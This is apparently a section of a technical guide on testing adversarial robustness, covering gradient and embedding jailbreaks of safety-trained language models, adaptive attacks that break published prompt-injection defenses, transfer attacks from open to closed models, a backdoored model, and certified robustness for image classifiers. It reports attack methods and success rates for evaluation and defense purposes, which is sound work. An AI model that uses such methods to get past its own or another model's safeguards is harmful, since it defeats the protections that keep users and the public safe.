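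A small change to a token's embedding is hard to turn back into text. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0.10, the closest value for any other token is 0.15, and the gradient is positive, so the attacker increases the number. A step of 0.01 gives 0.11, which matches no token, and rounding to the nearest token restores the original text. To change the token, the attacker has to increase the number by at least 0.05, which also changes thousands of other numbers. The gradient at the starting point may poorly predict how such a large change affects the loss, for the same reason that FGSM fails on a curved loss.

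A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to try. Gradient attacks on text therefore use gradients only to suggest promising replacements, then run the model on many of them to see which help. The best-known such attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Nasr and colleagues give its usual settings as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find one string of 20 tokens. That is about 38 times as many as AutoAttack needed per image on the strong CIFAR-10 model described earlier.

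The gradient helps attacks more on some models than on others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked three models that score texts. A retriever finds passages for a search query, a reranker sorts those passages, and a reward model rates replies so that developers can train other models on the ratings. The attacks edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, or a rejected reply until it outscored the preferred one. The table gives the average number of edits this took, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits.

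| Model | Typing errors and shuffled words | Swaps guided by the gradient | Swaps suggested by another language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 |
| Reranker | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 |
| Reward model | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 |

Using the gradient to choose edits worked best on the retriever and the reranker. On the reward model, it worked barely better than typing errors, and swaps chosen only to fit the context needed about half as many edits as the gradient method. The three models differ in size, design and task, so the results don't show which of these differences matters.

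Weak searches also undermine one of the most useful checks on a test. An attack on an image classifier should always succeed when the attacker can change the image without limit, so a failure shows that the attack is broken. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out that this check doesn't apply directly to language models. Automated attacks on text often fail even without limits and against undefended models, and skilled people still outperform them.

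### The sign step on embeddings

An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can give it altered embeddings instead of tokens. The attacker can then change the input by arbitrarily small amounts and use the sign step, as with pixels, to make a chosen reply more likely.

In their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues tested a gradient-sign attack on Llama2-7b-chat, an open model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They put no limit on the size of the change. The attack made the model begin a compliant reply to every request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Without the sign function, the attack still worked but took about ten times as many iterations.

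That result measures how often the model began to comply, not how often it gave harmful information that someone could use. Some replies broke down into repetition. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measured how toxic the replies were, and found a significant increase for most of the models it tested.

Schwinn and colleagues' 2024 tests covered four open models. Attacks built for a single request succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests when any harmful reply during the search counted as a success. In one setting, the success rate was 100% under this rule but 68.5% when they judged only the first reply that began as intended. When they built one attack for many requests at once, its last version did worse than earlier versions. A tester who kept only the last version would repeat the "silent success" error from tests of image classifiers.

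Attacks on embeddings are so strong that they can be hard to use for comparing defenses. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) introduces LIRA, a defense that trains a model to represent a harmful request internally as if it were a nearby harmless one. A stronger version, AdLIRA, also trains some of the model's layers to look for ways around the defense, so that other layers can learn to block them. In their tests, Easley and Farquhar found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods".

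Easley and Farquhar weakened the attack by making it ignore every slope below a very small threshold. They found that successful attacks barely changed the embeddings' length or direction, so limiting the size of the change, as ε does for images, would not have solved the problem. The table gives attack success rates on Gemma 2 9B. The text attack also uses gradients but must produce real tokens, and it counts as successful if any of up to ten versions works.

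| Training | Restricted embedding attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

Circuit breakers, an older defense that disrupts the model's internal response to harmful requests, does much better than ordinary safety training under the text attack but about the same under the embedding attack. It may have made harmful replies harder to reach through text without making the model much less able to produce them. AdLIRA improves the results under both attacks. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because people judged the replies to the text attack and a language model judged the replies to the embedding attack.

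Easley and Farquhar describe the embedding attack as a way to set an upper limit on what text attacks could achieve. A perfect search with no restrictions would set such a limit, because every text is also a sequence of embeddings. But the restricted attack may miss adversarial inputs that a better text attack would find, so AdLIRA's 49.2% is not an upper limit, even for attackers limited to text.

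### Open weights and text-only access

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run the same attacks. A real attacker has no reason to ignore small slopes, so for open-weight models the unrestricted result is the relevant one. It shows that training a model to refuse does little to stop a capable person who has the weights. They could also retrain the model. Schwinn and colleagues found in 2024 that attacking the embeddings took less computation than retraining and succeeded at least as often. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA doesn't protect against retraining either.

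The results are much weaker evidence about models that people can reach only through text. Altered embeddings don't correspond to words, so nobody can type them into a chat window. They also can't be used directly on another model, because each model has its own embeddings. Attacks on embeddings could succeed 100% of the time whether attacks through text succeed often or rarely.

An attacker can, however, use the gradients of an open model to find a text and then try that text on a closed one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested this with two open Qwen models, treating the larger one as closed. Texts found on the model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to the one with 8 billion. The success rate rose over the first few steps of the search and then levelled off, so searching longer on the small model didn't help. Djilani and colleagues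 saw the same pattern with substitute models for images.

Embedding attacks may still be useful for checking a test of an open-weight model. If an unrestricted embedding attack fails, the attack or the judge is probably faulty, since such attacks have succeeded almost everywhere else. This could partly substitute for the check used on image models, in which the attack can change the image without limit.

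### Static prompt sets and stronger attackers

Many developers test a defense with a static prompt set, a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. The list is easy to reuse and makes results easy to compare. But a defense may block the attacks on the list, or similar ones, without blocking new ones. Other developers run an existing attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense, often with little computation.

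Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses with stronger attacks. They searched for attacks in four ways: following gradients, using reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, repeatedly varying a pool of attacks and keeping the best, and asking people to write attacks. For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

| Defense | How it works | Attack success rate |
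|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside text | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimized safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | detect suspicious text | above 90% |
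| PIGuard | detects suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input makes the model forget a secret | all cases |
| MELON | runs the model again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 76% to 95% |

A static set of attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, had success rates as low as 1%. The new search raised the rates above 95% on the same benchmark. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for the static AgentDojo attacks, but the rate was 96% in the new test.

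The new attacks used a more thorough search than the static ones and could take the defense into account. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design and code, so most of the success required only a good search. The same seems to be true of the prompt-based defenses, since Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without them.

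More than 500 people took part in an online contest to break some of the defenses. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants together in all of them. The comparison favors the participants, since a case counted if any one of several hundred people solved it, but the automated search alone would still have missed almost a third of the failures.

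Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other methods. But a gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, close to the 98% for reinforcement learning. A tester can include a gradient attack but shouldn't treat its failure as evidence of robustness.

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense the way its original paper did. The attacks on detectors also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value, since one that a determined attacker can evade may still stop careless ones, but they found that detectors flagged more harmless inputs than the other defenses did.

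### A search that stops too soon

A short search can make a defense look much better than it is, even when the tester uses the right attack. Tamber and colleagues ran the same attack at two sizes against an ordinary retriever and one trained to resist typing errors and shuffled words. The attack keeps a small pool of altered passages, tries several new edits on each, and keeps the best for the next step.

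| | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Passages kept at each step | 8 | 16 |
| New edits tried on each | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum steps | 128 | 512 |
| Maximum edits tried | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Success on the ordinary retriever | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Success on the trained retriever | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Training appears to prevent 87% of the successful attacks when tested with the small search, but it prevents only 22% with the large search. The small search exaggerated the benefit because, for many passages, a successful attack on the trained model needed more edits than that search allowed.

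The training still raised the average number of edits in the large search from 63 to 263, again counting failures as 512. The defense slowed attacks more than it prevented them, and a single success rate can't show that.

The irrelevant passage either ranks first or doesn't, so this test needed no judge. Mistakes in judging replies therefore can't explain the difference between the two searches.

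### Success plotted against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that testers should report how much computation an attack needs as well as how often it succeeds. They count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A forward pass takes about two operations per model parameter for every token, so running a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 tokens takes about 0.8 trillion operations. They count a backward pass as twice that. They plot the attack success rate against the average computation, which gives a curve much like a robustness curve, but with computation in place of ε.

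They compared three attacks, with at most ten steps each:

- GCG uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to add to the request.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure.
- JailBroken picks at random from eight ready-made ways of disguising a request.

The attacks differ greatly in how much computation each step takes. In these tests, one GCG step tried 128 candidate texts and computed a gradient, while a JailBroken step needed only one reply from the target and a verdict from the judge. On the base version of Tulu 3, an open model with no safety training, GCG used 59.3 trillion operations to reach a success rate of 50%, and JailBroken used 9.2 trillion. A table of success rates after ten steps would not show this difference, because all three attacks had succeeded on every request by then.

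The table compares Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version its developers trained further to make it safer. It gives the attack success rates after ten steps on 200 harmful requests, averaged over ten runs, and the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | SafeRL | Operations to reach 50%, Qwen3-4B | Operations to reach 50%, SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.98 | 0.75 | 31.3 trillion | 44.8 trillion |
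| JailBroken | 0.86 | 0.83 | 21.2 trillion | 24.5 trillion |
| GCG | 0.36 | 0.67 | not reached | 189.0 trillion |

A tester who used only PAIR would conclude that safety training prevented harmful replies to about 46 of the 200 requests, while one who used only GCG would conclude that the training increased the number of harmful replies by 62. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered natural-language attacks like PAIR's but not the odd token strings that GCG finds. They didn't test this explanation separately.

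Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds on it, as testers do with images, would help settle which model is safer. On the original model, this combined rate is at least 98%, because PAIR alone achieves that. On SafeRL, it is at least 83%, the rate for JailBroken, but it could be as high as 100% if the attacks succeed on different requests. The published averages therefore can't show whether the training reduced the number of requests that at least one attack can break.

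The low GCG figure for the original model is also suspect. PAIR, which uses only the model's replies, succeeded on 98% of requests, while GCG, which has full access to the model, succeeded on 36%. This gap would be a warning sign on an image classifier, but it is weaker evidence here because PAIR can rewrite the whole request, while GCG can only add to it. However, GCG ran for only ten steps with 128 candidates each. That is 1,280 trials, or 0.5% of its usual 256,000, so the original model may have resisted GCG only because the search was so short.

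The computation an attack needs can also rise for reasons that have little to do with robustness. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on the 7-billion version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. But the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each pass takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase probably comes from running a larger model and not from extra search. An attacker who can find a working text on a smaller model avoids this added computation. For JailBroken, the required computation rose by a factor of only 2.8, and the success rate after ten steps fell slightly, from 0.99 to 0.94.

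Ehghaghi and colleagues list other limits of their study. None of the attacks was adaptive, a language model judged the replies, and some outputs may have been cut short. The curves therefore compare three standard attacks over a short range and don't measure the least effort an attacker would need.

### Ample resources or a stated cost

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computation, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. They distinguish a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of graphics processors, which they don't consider secure, from codes that no existing computer could break.

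Ehghaghi and colleagues start from the attacker's limited budget. Real attackers choose attacks that are worth the expense, so a defense that raises the cost enough may deter them even if it can still be broken. Security engineers have long rated systems by the work needed to break into them.

The two positions overlap. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as evidence that weak tests exaggerate robustness, and Nasr and colleagues would like to know how little compute their attacks could use. They disagree mainly about whether it should count in a defense's favor that the attacks tested against it needed a lot of compute.

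The measured amount of computation needed to attack a model should be treated with caution because it has the same bias as robust accuracy. The most efficient attack that a tester finds gives only an upper bound on the computation that the most efficient possible attack would need. On Qwen3-4B, a tester who used only GCG would report that the attack did not reach a 50% success rate within the computation limit, but JailBroken reached it with 21.2 trillion operations. A better attack could lower that figure again without any change to the model.

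Attackers can also share what they find. If one text works on many requests or many models, the first attacker has to search for it, but later ones can reuse it with almost no effort. The average effort needed for a first success is then a poor guide to the effort needed for large-scale misuse.

The effort an attack requires matters most when the model's owner can control it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count queries, slow down suspicious users and close accounts. It can reasonably measure how many queries an attack needs, provided that it tests strong attacks and includes attackers who prepare on another model. Once a developer has released the weights, nobody can count queries, so the test should assume that the attacker has ample resources.

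### Counting attempts

The number of attempts is a simpler measure of effort than computation, and may be more relevant for a hosted model. The success rate after one attempt doesn't determine the rate after many. For example, two hypothetical models might each give a harmful reply to 10% of single attempts. Model A has an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. Model B always fails on one request in ten and never on the others.

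| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% |

A persistent attacker can get almost anything from model A, while model B has a fixed set of weak points that its developer could try to repair. Publishing only the attack success rate for one attempt makes the two models look equally safe.

The way a test counts successful attacks should depend on the harm it is testing for. Schwinn and colleagues argue in *Soft Prompt Threats* that if a model must never reveal a piece of information, one correct answer in any number of attempts is a failure, so they measure the share of questions for which the secret appears at least once. Averaging over all replies would make a model that leaks everything once in a hundred attempts look 99% safe.

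Developers who report a rate "after ten attempts" should also state what changes between attempts. Repeating the same text tests only the randomness in the model's replies, while ten different attacks also test how well the defense generalizes.

### Simpler and more measurable objectives

Schwinn and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these difficulties come from trying to measure too much at once. A typical benchmark measures a model's values and robustness together. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. These models can score poorly on robustness for output they would produce without any attack.

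They propose testing one type of harm at a time, using open models so that other researchers can repeat the tests, and agreeing on shared benchmarks and leaderboards. They put more weight on reproducible results than on record success rates against commercial models, which can change without notice. They present these narrower tests as a supplement to broad assessments.

Because the text-scoring study defines failure exactly, Tamber and colleagues could measure the effect of a larger search without arguing about what counts as harm. Such a test does not, however, directly measure whether a chat model will give dangerous advice.

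A simple objective can also miss failures that a person would notice. Easley and Farquhar describe a model with a backdoor that makes it write a fixed hateful sentence when it sees a trigger. After training with circuit breakers, automatic tests suggested that the behavior was largely gone, but when they read the replies, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same idea in different words. They then counted any reply containing the word "hate" as a failure. This rule is still simple, but it is harder for a model to pass by accident.

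Narrow benchmarks also encourage developers to tune their models to the test, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. They suggested comparing results on old and new benchmarks to see how much of an improvement comes from such tuning. A tester can reduce this risk by fixing only the goal and the rule for success, and letting the attacker choose the text. Nasr and colleagues did this with AgentDojo, keeping its tasks but replacing its static attacks with their own search.

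## Deciding when to stop and what may be claimed

A tester usually stops when more effort no longer lowers the measured robust accuracy. By then, either few adversarial examples are left to find or the attack can't find the rest.

### When more effort stops helping

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to check that it stays level. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect the curve for white-box attacks to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and in one case they cite, even a white-box attack needed a million steps.

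If 500 randomly chosen images survive 200 steps of PGD and none fails at 400, the tester can be 95% confident that doubling the steps would break at most about 0.6% of such survivors. This result doesn't carry over to any other attack. If a defense rounds colour values, PGD gets a gradient of zero and its curve is flat from the first step, however vulnerable the model is. Strong attacks can get stuck too, as AutoAttack did on some of the images where Pan and colleagues' attack had succeeded.

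Agreement between two attacks is better evidence, but less so if they work in similar ways. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. The same method can be applied to the ResNet-34 results of Liu and colleagues, where PGD fooled 56.55% of the images, C&W 56.28%, and both 54.71%. If the two attacks were independent, the vulnerable share would be 56.55 × 56.28 ÷ 54.71, or 58.17%. Together they fooled 58.12%, so by this estimate, they missed almost nothing. A third attack, SDM, fooled 58.79%, which shows that the estimate was too low, probably because PGD and C&W both follow gradients and tend to miss the same images.

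Carlini and colleagues suggest adding attacks that use only the model's scores, attacks that use only its final label, and adversarial examples made on a similar model. Rounding the scores can stop score-based attacks, label-only attacks need many more queries, and randomized models defeat most attacks that work without gradients. PGD and the same attack without a random start count as one attack. PGD can't be the only test for a model trained on PGD examples.

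Stopping is easier to defend once several such attacks have levelled off and the diagnostic tests described earlier show no problem. It is easier still if outsiders have also tried and failed to break the model, though their failure means little if the developers made the model hard to test. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as testing them. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the trained model, the code and a one-line script that classifies an input with the full defense. Even then, few outsiders may try. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper retesting defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

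A tester can stop much sooner if robust accuracy has already fallen below what the product needs.

### Proving robustness instead of attacking

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a program has proved that no perturbation within ε changes the predicted label.

Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain such a proof. It replaces each input value with the range from ε below it to ε above it, then computes a range for every later value in the network, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible lead over every other label is positive, no adversarial example exists within ε.

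A toy network takes a single input, x = 0.5, which can vary by up to ε = 0.1. It computes a = 2x and b = x, and the correct label leads by a − b − 0.25. As x runs from 0.4 to 0.6, a runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and b from 0.4 to 0.6. The program combines the lowest a with the highest b and gets a worst-case lead of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05, so it can't certify the input. But a and b can't take those values at once, because both depend on x. The lead simplifies to x − 0.25, which is at least 0.15 over this range.

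A complete verifier would then divide the problem into smaller cases. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the worst-case lead is 0.05, and between 0.5 and 0.6 it is 0.15, so the proof succeeds. In a real network, the number of cases can grow exponentially. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), verifying the candidate models from one training method took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Developers therefore often include the interval bounds in the training loss, which makes the finished network easier to verify.

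Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and predicts the label with the most votes, without analysing the network's layers. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the method scales well and certifies predictions against any attack within an ℓ2 limit. It works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

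Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, where p is above one half. The certified ℓ2 distance is then

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The tester has to estimate p from a sample. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies and accepts a 0.1% chance of error.

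With σ = 0.25 and 9,000 of 10,000 votes for "cat", p is at least about 0.89 after allowing for sampling error, and the certified ℓ2 distance is 0.31. A unanimous vote would raise that distance only to 0.80, because 10,000 copies are too few to establish that p is above 0.9993. Covering every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. More noise can extend the certified distance, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The certificate applies only to the vote, so it doesn't cover a network deployed without the noise.

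### Certified and attacked accuracy in one setting

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They trained one network, the teacher, on adversarial examples, and the other, the student, to match the teacher's predictions while keeping its own interval bounds tight.

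| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy on these images lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so no future attack can lower the measured figure by more than 0.85 points. The teacher's could be from about 0% to 41.99%. The zero means only that the verifier proved nothing about the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each, not that the teacher is fragile. Even if those ten were a random sample, they are so few that the verifier might succeed on as many as 26% of the rest.

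These bounds don't show which network is more robust. AutoAttack is usually close to the best known attack on adversarially trained networks, so the teacher is probably more robust. But anyone who needs a guarantee has to choose the student and accept accuracy about 20 points lower on unaltered images.

The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for this setting is 40.39%, for a network called SortNet. Its design ensures that changing every input value by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so a lead of more than 2ε proves that such a change can't alter the prediction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes networks of this general type as the clear leaders at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 model in Pan and colleagues' tests kept 73.71% under AutoAttack. The two figures come from different models, so the 33-point gap doesn't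 measure what AutoAttack misses. Much of the gap may be accuracy lost in building a network that a program can verify.

Kaulen and colleagues found that newer training methods based on interval bounds had brought only marginal gains at 8/255. They also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the same images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were always worse. The proof for each image remains valid after tuning on the test images, but the reported percentage overstates how many new images the verifier could certify. Each certificate covers only the image it was computed for, so certified accuracy has a sampling error like any other test result.

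### Do worst-case tests overstate the risk?

Critics of worst-case testing can point out that real attackers rarely compute gradients or keep their changes within a norm limit. The phishing pages described in the first section support this point. Carlini and colleagues add that a malware author needs a file that still works, but it doesn't have to stay close to the original, and the author often can't directly change the values that the detector reads. They also doubt that many people have a financial motive to make a self-driving car misread a road sign.

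Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 95% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 87.3% right without an attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is the better choice only when more than about 14% of inputs are adversarial, a share few systems face. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. The 45.8% is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack, so both thresholds may be too low.

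Robust accuracy is a poor forecast of incidents. A model with 40% robust accuracy won't necessarily fail on 60% of its inputs in use. To estimate how often it will fail, a company needs to know who attacks the model, how often, by what means and with what losses. A record of past attacks provides some of that information, but it can become outdated as soon as attackers change their methods.

A worst-case test checks whether any small change causes an error. That matters when a single failure would do serious harm or when attackers have time to search. It is also a minimum test for attackers who ignore norm limits. A model that passes may still fail against them, so a norm-limited test can also understate the practical risk. For defenses that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing with random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions and increasing amounts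 of noise.

The objection can justify choosing a different threat model, but it doesn't justify using a weak attack within that threat model. For example, a company that expects attackers to crop and blur images should search thoroughly for harmful crops and blurs.

### What official guidance asks for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a NIST report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, classifies attacks and defenses and defines their terms. They intend this common language to inform other standards and future practice guides. The report is therefore a reference for planning a test, but it doesn't set one that a model must pass.

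The EU's AI Act imposes duties, but in general terms. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 15, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The summary describes robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A compliance document could therefore have a section on robustness that doesn't mention any attacks.

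Article 15(5) of the Act calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" but specifies no norm, limit or attack. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate those models with standardized, state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

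None of these articles expressly requires adaptive testing. Article 55 comes closest, but it doesn't require attacks to target the model's own safeguards, and a standardized method may well not do so. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in both articles and aims to inform the technical standards and measurement methods that would make them more precise. Until such standards call for adaptive attacks, a buyer who wants them should require them in the contract. Cinà and colleagues warn that a certification may be invalid if the tests behind it are flawed.

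### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a developer reports that a model is "62% robust at 8/255 under PGD-20". The number may be correct, but a reader needs several more facts to interpret it.

| Missing | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Norm | 8/255 suggests ℓ∞, but the claim doesn't say so |
| Images | the data set, their number and how the developer chose them determine how far the result generalizes |
| Accuracy without an attack | if it is 84% and the 62% counts only those images, robust accuracy is 52% |
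| Step size, loss and starts | 20 very short steps may never reach the limit |
| Code | some libraries' versions of an attack are much weaker than others |
| Parts of the system attacked | the attack may have left out a filter or random step |
| Result after 40 steps | without it, nobody knows whether the search had finished |
| Training method | the model may have overfitted to PGD |
| Other attacks | PGD may fail where a different attack succeeds |

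With some invented details filled in, the evidence supports this claim:

> We tested 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. The model classified 840 correctly before any attack. We then ran white-box PGD with cross-entropy loss, 20 steps of 2/255 and one random start. It found adversarial examples within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 for 220 of those 840. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is therefore at most 62%. We ran no other attacks and proved no lower bound.

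Now suppose the developer keeps testing. Running PGD for 40 steps breaks another 10 images, and the DLR version of APGD breaks another 35. Square Attack and an attack designed for this model break no others. The developer can now claim "at most 57.5%", with better reason to think the true figure is close to that. For new images from the same source, the figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

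### A reporting checklist

1. State what the attacker wants, knows and may change, including the norm.
2. Say how many images you tested, how you chose them and how many the model got right before the attack.
3. Show robust accuracy over a range of ε, and mark the customary value.
4. For each attack, give the code version, loss, step size, number of steps and number of starts.
5. Show what happened when you doubled the steps.
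6. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.
7. Describe the attack you designed for this model, and show that it works on a model with known weaknesses.
8. If the system can reject inputs, report how many unaltered ones it rejects.
9. Write "at most" before any figure that comes from an attack, and give certified accuracy separately.
10. Release the model, the code and the adversarial examples, or say who outside the team has tested them.
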